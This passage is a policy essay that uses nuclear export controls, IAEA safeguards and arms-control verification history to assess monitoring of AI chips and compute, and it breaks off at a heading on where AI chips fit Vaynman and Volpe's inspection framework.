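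Supporters of controls can find much in this story to back their case. If centrifuges are as easy to make as Kemp believes, it is odd that Pakistan, Iran, Libya and Iraq all looked abroad for help. According to the summary of an event at the think tank Carnegie (2010) with Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, two specialists on nuclear smuggling and trade, countries that pursue nuclear weapons rarely generate programmes on their own, which is the opposite of Kemp's view. A country that has to buy parts must also deal with middlemen, manufacturers and shipping companies, any of whom may talk to an intelligence agency. Libya's purchases exposed both Libya and its supplier.

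Kemp's side can reply that a country may buy what it could have made, because buying is usually quicker. Khan's network also ran for years before anyone stopped it. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987, and its programme stayed secret for more than 15 years. Even Albright, in Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, said after Khan's confession that a buyer could obtain the necessary items unnoticed. Smugglers also adapt, and *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that officials react to new methods of purchase when they should anticipate them.

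The case is therefore better evidence for watching trade than for blocking it. Controls were useful because they pushed buyers towards a black market that governments eventually penetrated. But watching trade works only against countries that buy abroad. If a country made simple centrifuges from uncontrolled materials, investigators would have no shipment to intercept and would have to find the plant by other means.

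### What controls have delayed

The best evidence that controls slow enrichment programmes comes from Iran. It had foreign blueprints in 1987 but began testing its first complete cascade only in April 2006, 19 years later. Union Carbide's small team had run a cascade within 15 months. Controls can't explain the whole difference, because the two programmes had very different staff and resources, and Iran suspended enrichment in late 2003 while it negotiated. Still, Iran took a long time even though it was determined and had stolen designs and a willing supplier.

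The delay did not last. As Kemp argued, controls are most useful against high-performance machines, and for many years Iran depended on an old, inefficient type. By May 2025, however, Iran's main plant at Natanz had 46 cascades of more powerful centrifuges and 36 of the original type, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*.

Jenkins accepts that controls slow states down by forcing them to develop the technology themselves and fix what goes wrong. The value of this delay depends on what governments do with the time. In Jenkins's view they used it well, by persuading almost every country to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Jenkins counts only nine states that are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and says that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up, or were talked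 out of it, well short of a weapon. That record seems slightly overstated, because North Korea did secret work as a member, left the treaty in 2003 and then tested a bomb.

Controls also work less well as more countries have the technology to sell. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, studied Russia, China and North Korea as suppliers of weapons technology and found that traditional nonproliferation methods hardly affected this trade, though they sometimes slowed programmes or raised their cost. Khan's network was similar, in that one recipient of forbidden technology became the source for the next.

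### Why so few states have the bomb

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, though some analysts had expected 25 or more. One of the ten, South Africa, gave them up. The number could be low because few states wanted the weapons, but supporters of controls often treat it as proof that controls worked. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at how many states tried, how many could have succeeded, and what stopped them.

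The political scientist Gheorghe makes the most developed case for the supply side in *Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market* (2019). Gheorghe cites Kemp on what states can build for themselves but thinks trade mattered more. When many countries compete to sell nuclear technology, a buyer can play them off against one another and get better equipment with fewer conditions. Great powers can prevent this by organising the sellers into a cartel. This is easiest when one power dominates and hardest when several are bitter rivals.

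Gheorghe tested the theory by tracing the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when sales were largely unrestricted. In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union began to organise the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply. Two more states had acquired weapons by 1990. Between 1991 and 2014, North Korea acquired weapons and South Africa gave them up.

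The timing fits, but the study does not address much of Kemp's argument. Gheorghe deliberately does not examine why states want nuclear weapons, so a fall in demand after 1974 could have produced the same pattern. The trade figures cover only whole facilities sold by governments, not the separate parts and black-market sales through which Pakistan, Iran and Libya obtained their centrifuges. Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, offers two other explanations for the trend. Treaties and norms against nuclear weapons grew stronger over the same period. Suppliers also learned from India's 1974 test that sharing this technology was dangerous, which may have made them more careful whatever the balance of power.

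Demand for nuclear weapons was not negligible. The Belfer Center's *Atomic Marketplace*, a notice for a seminar by Gheorghe, reports that 60 countries have sought to use atomic energy and 31 developed weapons programmes. Ten of the 31 succeeded, so 21 governments started a programme but ended without a bomb. The count alone doesn't show whether export controls, American pressure, a change of government or second thoughts stopped them.

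The countries that acquired centrifuges are a better test because they had already passed the supposed chokepoint, and most of them did not go on to build weapons. Kemp thinks such states, including Italy and Sweden, valued their ties with the United States and other countries more than a weapon they had no pressing need for. In *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe (2015) finds the same restraint over five decades among states able to produce weapons material, but he adds that only a handful of countries have ever had that ability. The restraint supports Kemp's view, but the small number of capable states is harder to reconcile with it, unless most states never tried to gain the ability because they saw no need.

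Both sides of the debate can cite Brazil. Gheorghe's *Market of Doom* presents it as a latecomer that faced a united front of suppliers. Yet Brazil built its own centrifuges and still enriches uranium. The suppliers may have slowed it down, but Brazil decided not to build a bomb for political reasons.

Kemp's theory also has a gap in its evidence, because no country has yet made its first bomb by the route that worries him most, a simple centrifuge developed entirely at home. Only Pakistan made its first bomb with centrifuge-enriched uranium, and it used stolen designs. The route may be harder than it looks, but if the technical barrier fell in the 1970s and 1980s, and more than a dozen countries got past it without using their centrifuges to make a first bomb, restraint is the more likely explanation for most of them. Controls probably mattered more in the few cases where a government badly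 wanted a bomb and ran its programme poorly, such as Libya.

Supply and demand also affect each other. Controls can lower demand, because a long and expensive project will put off a government that is only mildly interested, but they can also raise it. Wood and colleagues, including Kemp, observed that efforts to keep centrifuges from Iran helped to turn them into a symbol of national power, which made the programme popular at home. Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, similarly concluded from data on countries' nuclear behaviour between 1945 and 2012 that policies succeed more by reducing demand than by reducing capability, and that the most common forms of coercion are more likely to encourage a weapons programme than to reverse it. Such comparisons are difficult, though, because governments use coercion mostly against the states that are hardest to persuade.

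Gheorghe expects more states to acquire nuclear weapons as the world returns to several rival great powers, and Early suggested in 2020 that 10 to 20 years would show whether this is right. Cooperation among those powers is already weakening. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, describes Russia and China as spoilers, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons lapsed in February 2026. But demand for nuclear weapons may also be rising. Mann-Benn (2026) writes in *Deterrence Without the Bomb?* that governments appear to have learned from the US-Israeli war on Iran that only a nuclear weapon reliably deters an attack. If more states do build bombs, their number won't settle the argument. Better evidence will be whether they bought enrichment plants from competing suppliers, as Gheorghe would expect, or built simple ones themselves.

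### If chips follow the same course

Kemp's history shows how a bottleneck can disappear, though it gives no reason to think that advanced chips are easy to make now. Chip factories today have much more in common with Oak Ridge than with a plant in a school cafeteria, and no team of 15 has built an EUV machine in 15 months. But the United States had tried the centrifuge and given up on it before learning of a better version from a released prisoner. Today's leading companies may likewise have overlooked or dismissed a cheaper way to print chips, or a way to train dangerous models on fewer or worse ones, and people who rely on ASML's monopoly have to allow for that.

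Market share would give little warning that a country could make enriched uranium or chips good enough for military use. Early centrifuges were too inefficient to compete in the fuel market, but they were good enough for a bomb. A government that wanted AI for military purposes might similarly accept chips that cost more, used more power and failed more often than TSMC's. China's chip industry is the obvious place to look for such chips.

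One part of Kemp's explanation applies less well to chips. Countries caught up in centrifuge technology because a bomb needs no better machine today than it did in the 1960s, whereas the best AI chips improve every year. A country that learned to make the chips of 2020 would still be far behind. That gap is reassuring to a government that wants to keep its lead over a rival. It is less reassuring if the concern is a fixed danger, such as a model that can help its user make a biological weapon, because once older chips are good enough for that, they remain good enough even as newer chips improve.

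If the chip chokepoint is temporary, denial will work only while it lasts. A government could instead use its present advantage to negotiate a system for counting chips, which could outlast the monopoly if its members still wanted it. They would need a reason to, and Kemp's remedy is harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons, because most countries are content to live without a bomb but very few would agree to live without advanced AI. Any stigma or agreement would have to cover only particular uses of AI, or training above a certain size.

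## The case that nuclear experience is a poor guide to AI

Kemp disputes the first premise, about what happened with uranium. In 2026 other critics, several of them nuclear specialists, disputed the second, that AI chips resemble enrichment closely enough for nuclear experience to be a guide. One of these critics, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, still admires the nuclear system. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty a crowning achievement of the nuclear age.

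Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common. Bill Gates made one in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both pointed to the IAEA as a model, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an equivalent agency for AI.

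In February 2026 more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks met in Washington to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. They found the comparison useful but incomplete, and doubted that an agency modelled on the IAEA would suit AI. Panda wrote his essay for this meeting. Later that year he and Christopher LaRoche, a political scientist, published a critique of the comparison in *Foreign Affairs*, and Rebecca Gibbons discussed parts of the comparison that she thought others had neglected.

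### A general-purpose technology in private hands

Panda notes that only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon, and that physics determines roughly how much of either a bomb needs. The IAEA could therefore set its significant quantities mostly in advance. Panda doubts that anyone can work out a similar figure for chips, because the danger of an AI system also depends on its data, design and training.

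Governments can still set a compute threshold, and some have. The revoked American reporting rule began at 10²⁶ operations, while the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training above 10²⁴. A reporting rule and a ban need not use the same threshold, but a hundredfold gap suggests that the numbers are policy choices more than measurements. Physicists also disagree about the IAEA's figures, but by less than a factor of a hundred.

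AI is also useful for almost everything, which is the AI Frontiers article's main objection. It argues that governments can't withhold any input to AI the way they can withhold enriched uranium, though compute comes closest. Sastry and colleagues, by contrast, rate compute highly on how easily it can be withheld. Both have a point. A supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, but refusing does much more harm when banks, hospitals and shops all want chips than it does with enriched uranium, which hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry wants.

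The other difference is that governments funded and ran nuclear weapons research, whereas private companies lead in AI and fund most of it. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion. Panda adds that states have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, while private firms develop, make and distribute compute.

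This contrast is much weaker if the comparison is with civilian nuclear power. Commercial companies run many of the reactors and enrichment plants that IAEA inspectors visit. The state makes the promise and obliges its companies to cooperate, and a government could do the same with the owners of data centres. These owners would probably resist harder than a power company, because they have more trade secrets to protect and their customers have confidential data on the machines.

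Private control matters more when a company decides to release a model. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also make decisions that could harm millions of people, but the harm would come later, when others misuse the model. Gibbons quotes the *Foreign Affairs* essay's claim that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. Even a complete count of chips would give inspectors no say over such a release.

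Gibbons finds the comparison helpful here as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and members of the US Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

### Institutions that took decades

Governments built the nuclear system slowly, and often after a shock. The United Nations set up an atomic energy commission in early 1946, months after Hiroshima. President Eisenhower began the Atoms for Peace programme in 1953, four years after the first Soviet test. The first treaty restricting nuclear tests came in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970.

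Panda warns that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment". It may improve gradually while armies and businesses adopt it, as they adopted electricity and aviation, so that no single event forces governments to act. Even a sudden advance could go unnoticed, because training a far more capable model would not leave traces in the atmosphere the way a nuclear test does. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive traces. Even with that evidence, analysts disagreed about whether a weapon had produced them, and President Truman apparently remained doubtful well after that year.

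The nuclear system also rests on a bargain. In return for forgoing nuclear weapons and accepting inspections, states got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear-armed states would work towards disarmament. Panda thinks it would be very hard to find terms for AI that would satisfy the countries that have it, those that nearly have it and those that don't.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains part of such a bargain, since members would get access to chips in exchange for inspections. But the benefit would be harder to separate from the danger with AI than with nuclear power. A country can run a power station without making highly enriched uranium, but one that wants AI to speed up its medical research may well want the most capable model available, which is also the model other countries fear.

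Participants at the Washington meeting preferred to start small, with limits on especially dangerous uses, shared methods of testing and regular talks between experts. This overlaps with the supporters' position, since Baker also found that strong nuclear inspections grew out of weak ones. The two sides disagree about whether there will be enough time for the same to happen with AI, and nuclear history can't settle that.

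### Racing and secrecy

Some critics worry more about what the nuclear comparison leads people to do than about whether it is accurate. Gibbons points to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, a goal that is hard to reconcile with a race.

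Before the 2026 debate, *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's security research centre, CISAC, warned that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Several people at the Washington meeting made the more practical criticism that the Manhattan Project was a secret government programme, whereas the American government is not the main builder of AI and can't manage it through central control and secrecy.

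None of this shows that the comparison causes racing. Officials who already want to beat China may find the Manhattan Project a convenient precedent, and others have used nuclear history to argue for treaties. It is more plausible that the comparison encourages secrecy. A government that regarded its AI companies as a new Manhattan Project would want to keep foreigners, above all inspectors, out of their data centres.

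### What the defenders borrow

Supporters of chip monitoring can make their case without much of the comparison that these critics attack. Sastry and colleagues compare uranium and chips mainly as physical goods, and Baker borrows nuclear inspection methods. Neither argument relies on Cold War ideas about deterrence or assumes that AI will affect the world as the bomb did.

Supporters also limit their claims to part of AI. Heim (2025) and co-authors consider how states could check compliance with rules on AI development and deployment involving thousands of high-end chips, while keeping the details confidential. They do not propose inspecting every use of a general-purpose technology.

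This answers much of the objection about private companies, because civilian nuclear inspections already cover them. It is also a good answer to the charge of encouraging a race, at least as a criticism of the argument itself. Politicians may still hear "nuclear" and think of the Manhattan Project, so supporters have reason to be careful with the word.

But borrowing only the methods doesn't establish how many chips are dangerous, or give governments 25 years to build an institution. In addition, inspectors developed the methods for two different jobs, and success in one is weak evidence about the other.

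### Safeguards and arms control

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes verification within a state from verification between states. IAEA safeguards are the first kind, and check that a state's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms control is the second kind, in which rivals agree on a limit and each judges whether the other's behaviour is consistent with it.

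| | IAEA safeguards | Arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Usually a state without nuclear weapons | Rival states, to each other |
| What inspectors look for | Civilian material that has gone missing | Weapons or tests that break the agreed limits |
| Who checks | An international agency | Usually the rivals themselves, sometimes with an international network |
| Possible AI counterpart | Checking a country's civilian data centres | Checking that the United States and China both keep to a limit on training |

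Arms control has no standard form. The INF Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up a whole class of ground-launched missiles and allowed very intrusive inspections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on a worldwide network of sensors that can detect distant explosions.

Panda and McKeon observe that people who write about AI often move freely between arms control and checks on civilian nuclear programmes. The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, does this in a podcast when it says that adversaries needed to know how many warheads and how much enriched uranium the other side had, and whether a device was for a weapon or a power plant. Counting warheads is a job for arms control, while checking that a power programme stays peaceful is a job for the IAEA. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses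 only arms control. Its precedent is the American team that spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

Proposals for AI tend to mix arms control with safeguards because they need both. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China restrain each other, which is arms control, and would also register chips in every member country, which looks more like safeguards. Baker's scheme combines random checks of registered items, like the IAEA's, with guards at factory exits, like those at the missile plant.

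The nuclear record is a weaker guide to AI than it looks. The clean history that supporters of the comparison cite, at plants under full safeguards, comes from states that had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would most need to cover the United States and China, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige either to accept the same inspections, because it recognises both as nuclear-weapon states.

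For a promise between two rivals, arms control is the better precedent, and its record is more mixed. Inspections under the INF Treaty worked for years, but the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. Few arms control treaties have had to cover a large civilian industry. Missiles number in the thousands and have no civilian buyers, whereas there are millions of AI chips, most of them doing commercial work. An AI agreement would therefore need rivals to consent to accounting on the scale of the IAEA's, and no nuclear agreement has had to combine the two in quite this way.

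### Politics before technology

Panda and McKeon say that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification were political, both within countries and between them, though they accept that the available instruments also limited what inspectors could do. They expect the main obstacles for AI to be political too. The Center for Humane Technology instead credits nuclear agreements largely to technology, because rivals could not trust each other's promises until they could check them.

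Daley (2026) uses the 1963 test-ban talks in *Proving the Negative* to introduce three warnings for AI. The talks offer some support for each side. Seismometers could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but the two governments also disagreed over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. The missile factory is clearer evidence for Panda and McKeon, because guards and X-ray machines existed long before the Soviet government became willing, in 1987, to let Americans stand at the gate. Vaynman and Volpe try to explain when governments will agree to such access in their theory of arms control.

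Technology can still make the politics easier. A human inspector remembers what he sees, and a rival may be as interested in a country's secrets as in its violations. Lawfare points out that code can check one thing and record nothing else, and that both sides can read the code beforehand. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated a version of this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using private data from more than one organisation. These were willing partners, though. The United States and China would also have to trust the machines that ran the code.

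Panda and McKeon still want researchers to do technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, so that governments have something to use when the politics change. The Joint Verification Experiments of 1988 are a precedent for this. American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later both countries ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests.

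In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Supporters of monitoring could accept this and keep most of their case, because international inspection depends on domestic records. IAEA inspectors start from a state's own accounts of its nuclear material, and a government with no register of the AI chips on its territory would have no comparable accounts to give inspectors.

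### Resilience instead of restriction

The case for resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand misuse of AI, doesn't depend on nuclear history. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, governments can't rely on keeping such models from dangerous people, and societies will have to become more resilient. They call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI and want to make it central. For example, software companies could repair security holes faster, hospitals could keep more protective equipment, and water companies could make sure they can run their pumps by hand when a network fails.

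Narayanan and Kapoor had explained the reasoning behind this a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so a normal technology can still have enormous effects. Societies made electricity safer with fuses, insulation and wiring codes rather than by trying to limit who could have it.

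Kapoor and colleagues think that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics are wrong to expect superintelligence to transform society by itself, and that both pay too little attention to the organisations and laws that slow its effects. The critics therefore concentrate on slowing the technology. A treaty that limits training runs, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, is an attempt to do that.

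Still, Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad range of defences and accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. They disagree with supporters of chip monitoring mostly about priorities, though the disagreement also depends on which danger one has in mind. Resilience is a promising defence against cyberattacks, because a company that fixes a flaw in its software is safe from everyone who would have used it. It is less reassuring against an engineered virus, which could kill many people before hospitals and vaccine makers could respond, and people who fear losing control of AI doubt that any society could withstand that.

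Monitoring could also improve resilience, even if it never stopped anyone from getting a model. If governments knew who was training the largest models, they would have some warning of what many other people would soon be able to do, and could start repairing software or stockpiling equipment. They would have that warning only as long as dangerous abilities appeared first in models that need a great many chips.

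## Which technologies states have let others inspect

Whether states have let others inspect a technology does not closely match how few sites it depends on. We would expect it to if nuclear inspections work because enrichment takes place at a few large plants. International inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories in many countries, although the chemical industry does not depend on a few sites. During the Cold War, every satellite left from one of a few well-known launch sites, yet the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to inspect each other's satellites for weapons.

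*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that states accept inspection when inspectors can see what they need to see without learning much else. This explanation of the record does not depend on the number of sites.

### Detection and disclosure

One of the two variables in Vaynman and Volpe's theory is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the object looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how long a civilian version takes to convert. A battleship is easy to distinguish from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, a state can cheat without hiding the technology, so others have to look more closely.

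Integration, meaning how widely a country's armed forces and economy use a technology, determines how much an inspection reveals by accident. An inspector checking one type of drone may discover weak points in other drones with similar parts, or notice what else is on the base. A visit to a civilian drone factory could help a commercial rival, or show an enemy what to bomb in a war. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about their military secrets and almost as much about commercial ones.

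The two variables produce four situations:

| | Military use is easy to tell from civilian use | Military use is hard to tell from civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses (low integration)** | Permissive zone: few obstacles to an agreement | Detection problem: inspectors must look closely, but learn little else |
| **Many uses (high integration)** | Disclosure problem: close inspection would reveal secrets, but states can manage with less | Dead zone: only close inspection would work, and it would reveal too much |

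The theory covers only how technology affects the prospects for an agreement, all else being equal. Rivalry, domestic politics and the balance of power can still prevent an agreement in the permissive zone or, occasionally, produce one in the dead zone.

### Twenty-four technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used as a weapon, or to carry one, since the industrial revolution, and counted 24. Some changed so much over time that they appear twice, which makes 29 episodes.

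| Situation | Episodes | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Agreements on both |
| Detection problem | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemicals, biology before 1953, rockets before 1970 | Close inspection of nuclear technology and chemicals, a narrow agreement on biology, none on the other three |
| Disclosure problem | 16 | Aircraft, artillery, warships, cruise missiles | Agreements on all, with three imposed on defeated countries; otherwise states relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
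| Dead zone | 5 | Biology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 | One treaty, on biology, without verification |

Vaynman and Volpe count 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. This tally is weaker evidence than it seems, because they drew up the categories, scored the technologies and judged the results themselves.

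Technologies whose situation changed are better evidence. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. American satellites could find the Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch pads for missiles and for space exploration. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both missile and space sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket looked different. Missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from open pads surrounded by a lot of equipment. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Satellite cameras had also improved, but American intelligence reports from the time emphasized the changes in the rockets more.

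Limits on space weapons became harder to verify as the technology developed. In the 1960s American analysts could identify what most Soviet satellites were for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspectors. Later spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock, and a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. Armies had also come to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a full ban, and that the information inspectors would gain could create an unacceptable risk.

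Three rounds of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Launch was a bottleneck, since very few countries could put anything into orbit and the launch sites were well known, but observers could not tell from a launch what the satellite could do. General hostility cannot be the whole explanation for the failure, because in the same years the two governments signed one missile treaty with intrusive inspections and negotiated most of another.

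### Nuclear technology

Nuclear technology should be a poor candidate for an agreement by the first variable, since a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. In 1967 an American official explained that intelligence could often find a nuclear plant, but that knowing what went on inside usually required an inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore let states without nuclear weapons enrich uranium if they accepted IAEA inspectors.

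Inspectors knew where to go because there were few plants, but the owners still had to let them in. Vaynman and Volpe think states agreed because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. An inspector at an enrichment plant learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they worried only about nuclear technology. They also thought Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could check that West Germany was not building a bomb.

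*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares two hypothetical bans, one on producing bomb material and one on assembling it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Assembly is quick, needs little space and could happen at any of many military bases, where a government could pass off the tests as work on ordinary explosives. Inspectors checking for assembly would have to enter places full of other secrets. The enrichment bottleneck therefore probably did help make inspection acceptable, partly because it kept inspectors away from those secrets.

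### Chemicals

The chemical industry makes more than 70,000 substances at thousands of sites, and much of its equipment can make several of them. In the online appendix to their study, Vaynman and Volpe point out that the nerve agent sarin and the industrial compound ethylene glycol are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids. Chlorine and phosgene are ordinary industrial chemicals that armies have used as weapons. If the chokepoint argument is right, a technology this diffuse should be impossible to inspect.

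Talks on a complete ban on chemical weapons began in 1980. Western governments insisted on mandatory inspections, which the Soviet Union accepted in 1987. Negotiators still needed a way to check thousands of civilian factories without exposing trade secrets or unrelated military work. They agreed on "managed access", under which inspectors may go to any site but the owner may lock documents in a safe and cover sensitive equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and by about 2021 only North Korea, Egypt, Israel and South Sudan remained outside it.

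The convention also sorts chemicals into three lists. The first contains warfare agents and their closest ingredients, which have few peaceful uses. The second contains chemicals that industry uses in small quantities, and the third contains those it uses in bulk. Inspectors can treat each list differently, which helps them focus their work, though less than a physical bottleneck would.

Chemical companies also had reasons to find inspection easier to accept. Many governments already inspected their plants and required detailed reports, because the plants could poison people nearby. The industry was old, and by the 1990s its processes held few secrets that would have given a competitor much advantage. The companies also helped write the inspection rules. Chemical weapons belonged to small specialist military units, so inspectors' visits put few other military secrets at risk.

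### Biology since 1953

Vaynman and Volpe give biology and chemistry the same scores in their data. In both fields, military uses are few, civilian uses are many, and the two are hard to tell apart. Yet they place chemicals among the technologies that states can inspect and biology since 1953 in the dead zone, because the biotechnology industry had many valuable new secrets and fought hard against inspections, whereas the chemical industry had fewer and cooperated.

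That is a reasonable explanation of the difference, but it comes from the history of the negotiations, which the theory is meant to predict. No one in 1970 could have forecast from the two scores alone that chemical plants would open to inspectors and biological laboratories would not. They would also have needed to know how many secrets each industry had and whether its owners were already used to inspectors.

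The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Its drafters left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections. The United States also saw little need for them. It had decided that biological weapons had little military use, was ending its own programme, and assumed that the Soviets had few reasons to cheat. But the Soviets went on to invest heavily in a secret programme, which other countries found hard to detect.

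Commercial secrets explain little of this first failure. The data set dates the change to 1953, when scientists learned the structure of DNA, but the technique that made genetic engineering a business dates from 1973, after governments had finished the treaty. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982. The theory explains the later failure much better. When governments tried to add inspections, in talks that collapsed in the early 2000s, biotechnology companies had many commercial secrets to protect and suitable equipment had spread almost everywhere. Daley adds that governments quarrelled over export controls and research on defences against biological attack.

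*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) offers a more political explanation. It scores 31 arms control agreements out of 100 for the strength of their verification, based on such things as how many checks an agreement has, how far inspectors may go and whether the other side can refuse a visit. The Biological Weapons Convention gets 18.82, while the START I treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons gets 58.69. Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but with so many exceptions that Wan and colleagues think political conditions matter more than danger. The treaties with the highest scores were mostly between two equal rivals, each with the same reasons to demand inspections. Equal rivalry cannot be essential, however, because almost every country has accepted chemical inspections. The team produced the scores at a two-day research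 event using weights it chose itself, so the ranking matters more than the exact scores.

### Screening orders for DNA

Nobody can inspect every laboratory, so people who worry about biological weapons have turned to the companies that make DNA to order. These companies can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before shipping. Many leading American firms already follow such standards, according to the Center for Health Security's *CHS Commends Senators New Bill to Create Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026).

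Gene synthesis companies screen orders largely by choice. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an opinion piece from an American think tank, describes a 2024 federal screening framework that leaves out buyers without federal funding. In May 2025 an executive order directed the White House science office to add enforcement to the framework and work out how to cover those buyers.

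A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026 would go further by having the Commerce Department make screening compulsory for the companies, as National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reported in March. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks legislation, lists audits of the companies, fines of up to $750,000 and a way to detect customers who split a suspicious order among several suppliers. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton reports that two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, support the bill. They have good reason to, since they already pay for screening and competitors that don't would have to start.

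Screening could make it harder for a small group to order a dangerous virus in pieces. It would do much less to stop a government, which can make its own DNA, and it would become less effective against everyone as benchtop DNA synthesizers improve. The sponsors seem to accept these limits, since the findings in the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describe screening as a stopgap while the government prepares a fuller system. Screening avoids the disclosure problem only because no foreign inspector takes part. A company checks its own customers under its own country's law, so other governments would learn little about whether that country was complying with the 1972 convention.

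### Cyber weapons

Cyber attackers and defenders use the same tools. Both use the free program Nmap, for example, to find weak points in a network. Banks hire specialists to break into their systems with the latest methods, a trade worth $1 billion to $2 billion in 2021. An inspector who found such tools would not know whether they were meant for attack or defence, and examining them closely enough to find out might reveal how to defeat the owner's defences.

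American and Russian delegations discussed a ban in 1996. Russia then repeatedly proposed disarmament treaties at the United Nations, and the United States opposed them. Vaynman and Volpe count this as strong support for their theory. But a country that thought it was ahead and saw no reason to give up its advantage would likely also have refused, so the case does not distinguish between the two explanations very well.

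Governments have found it easier to agree on conduct. In 2015 the United States and China reached a narrow agreement to reduce industrial espionage, and in 2021 UN members endorsed nonbinding rules on state-sponsored attacks, without verification. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may have to rely on such rules for other technologies in the dead zone, including AI. Observers can see the effects of an attack without searching anyone's computers, but only after the damage is done, so these rules are poorly suited to dangers as great as an engineered pandemic.

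### Where AI chips belong

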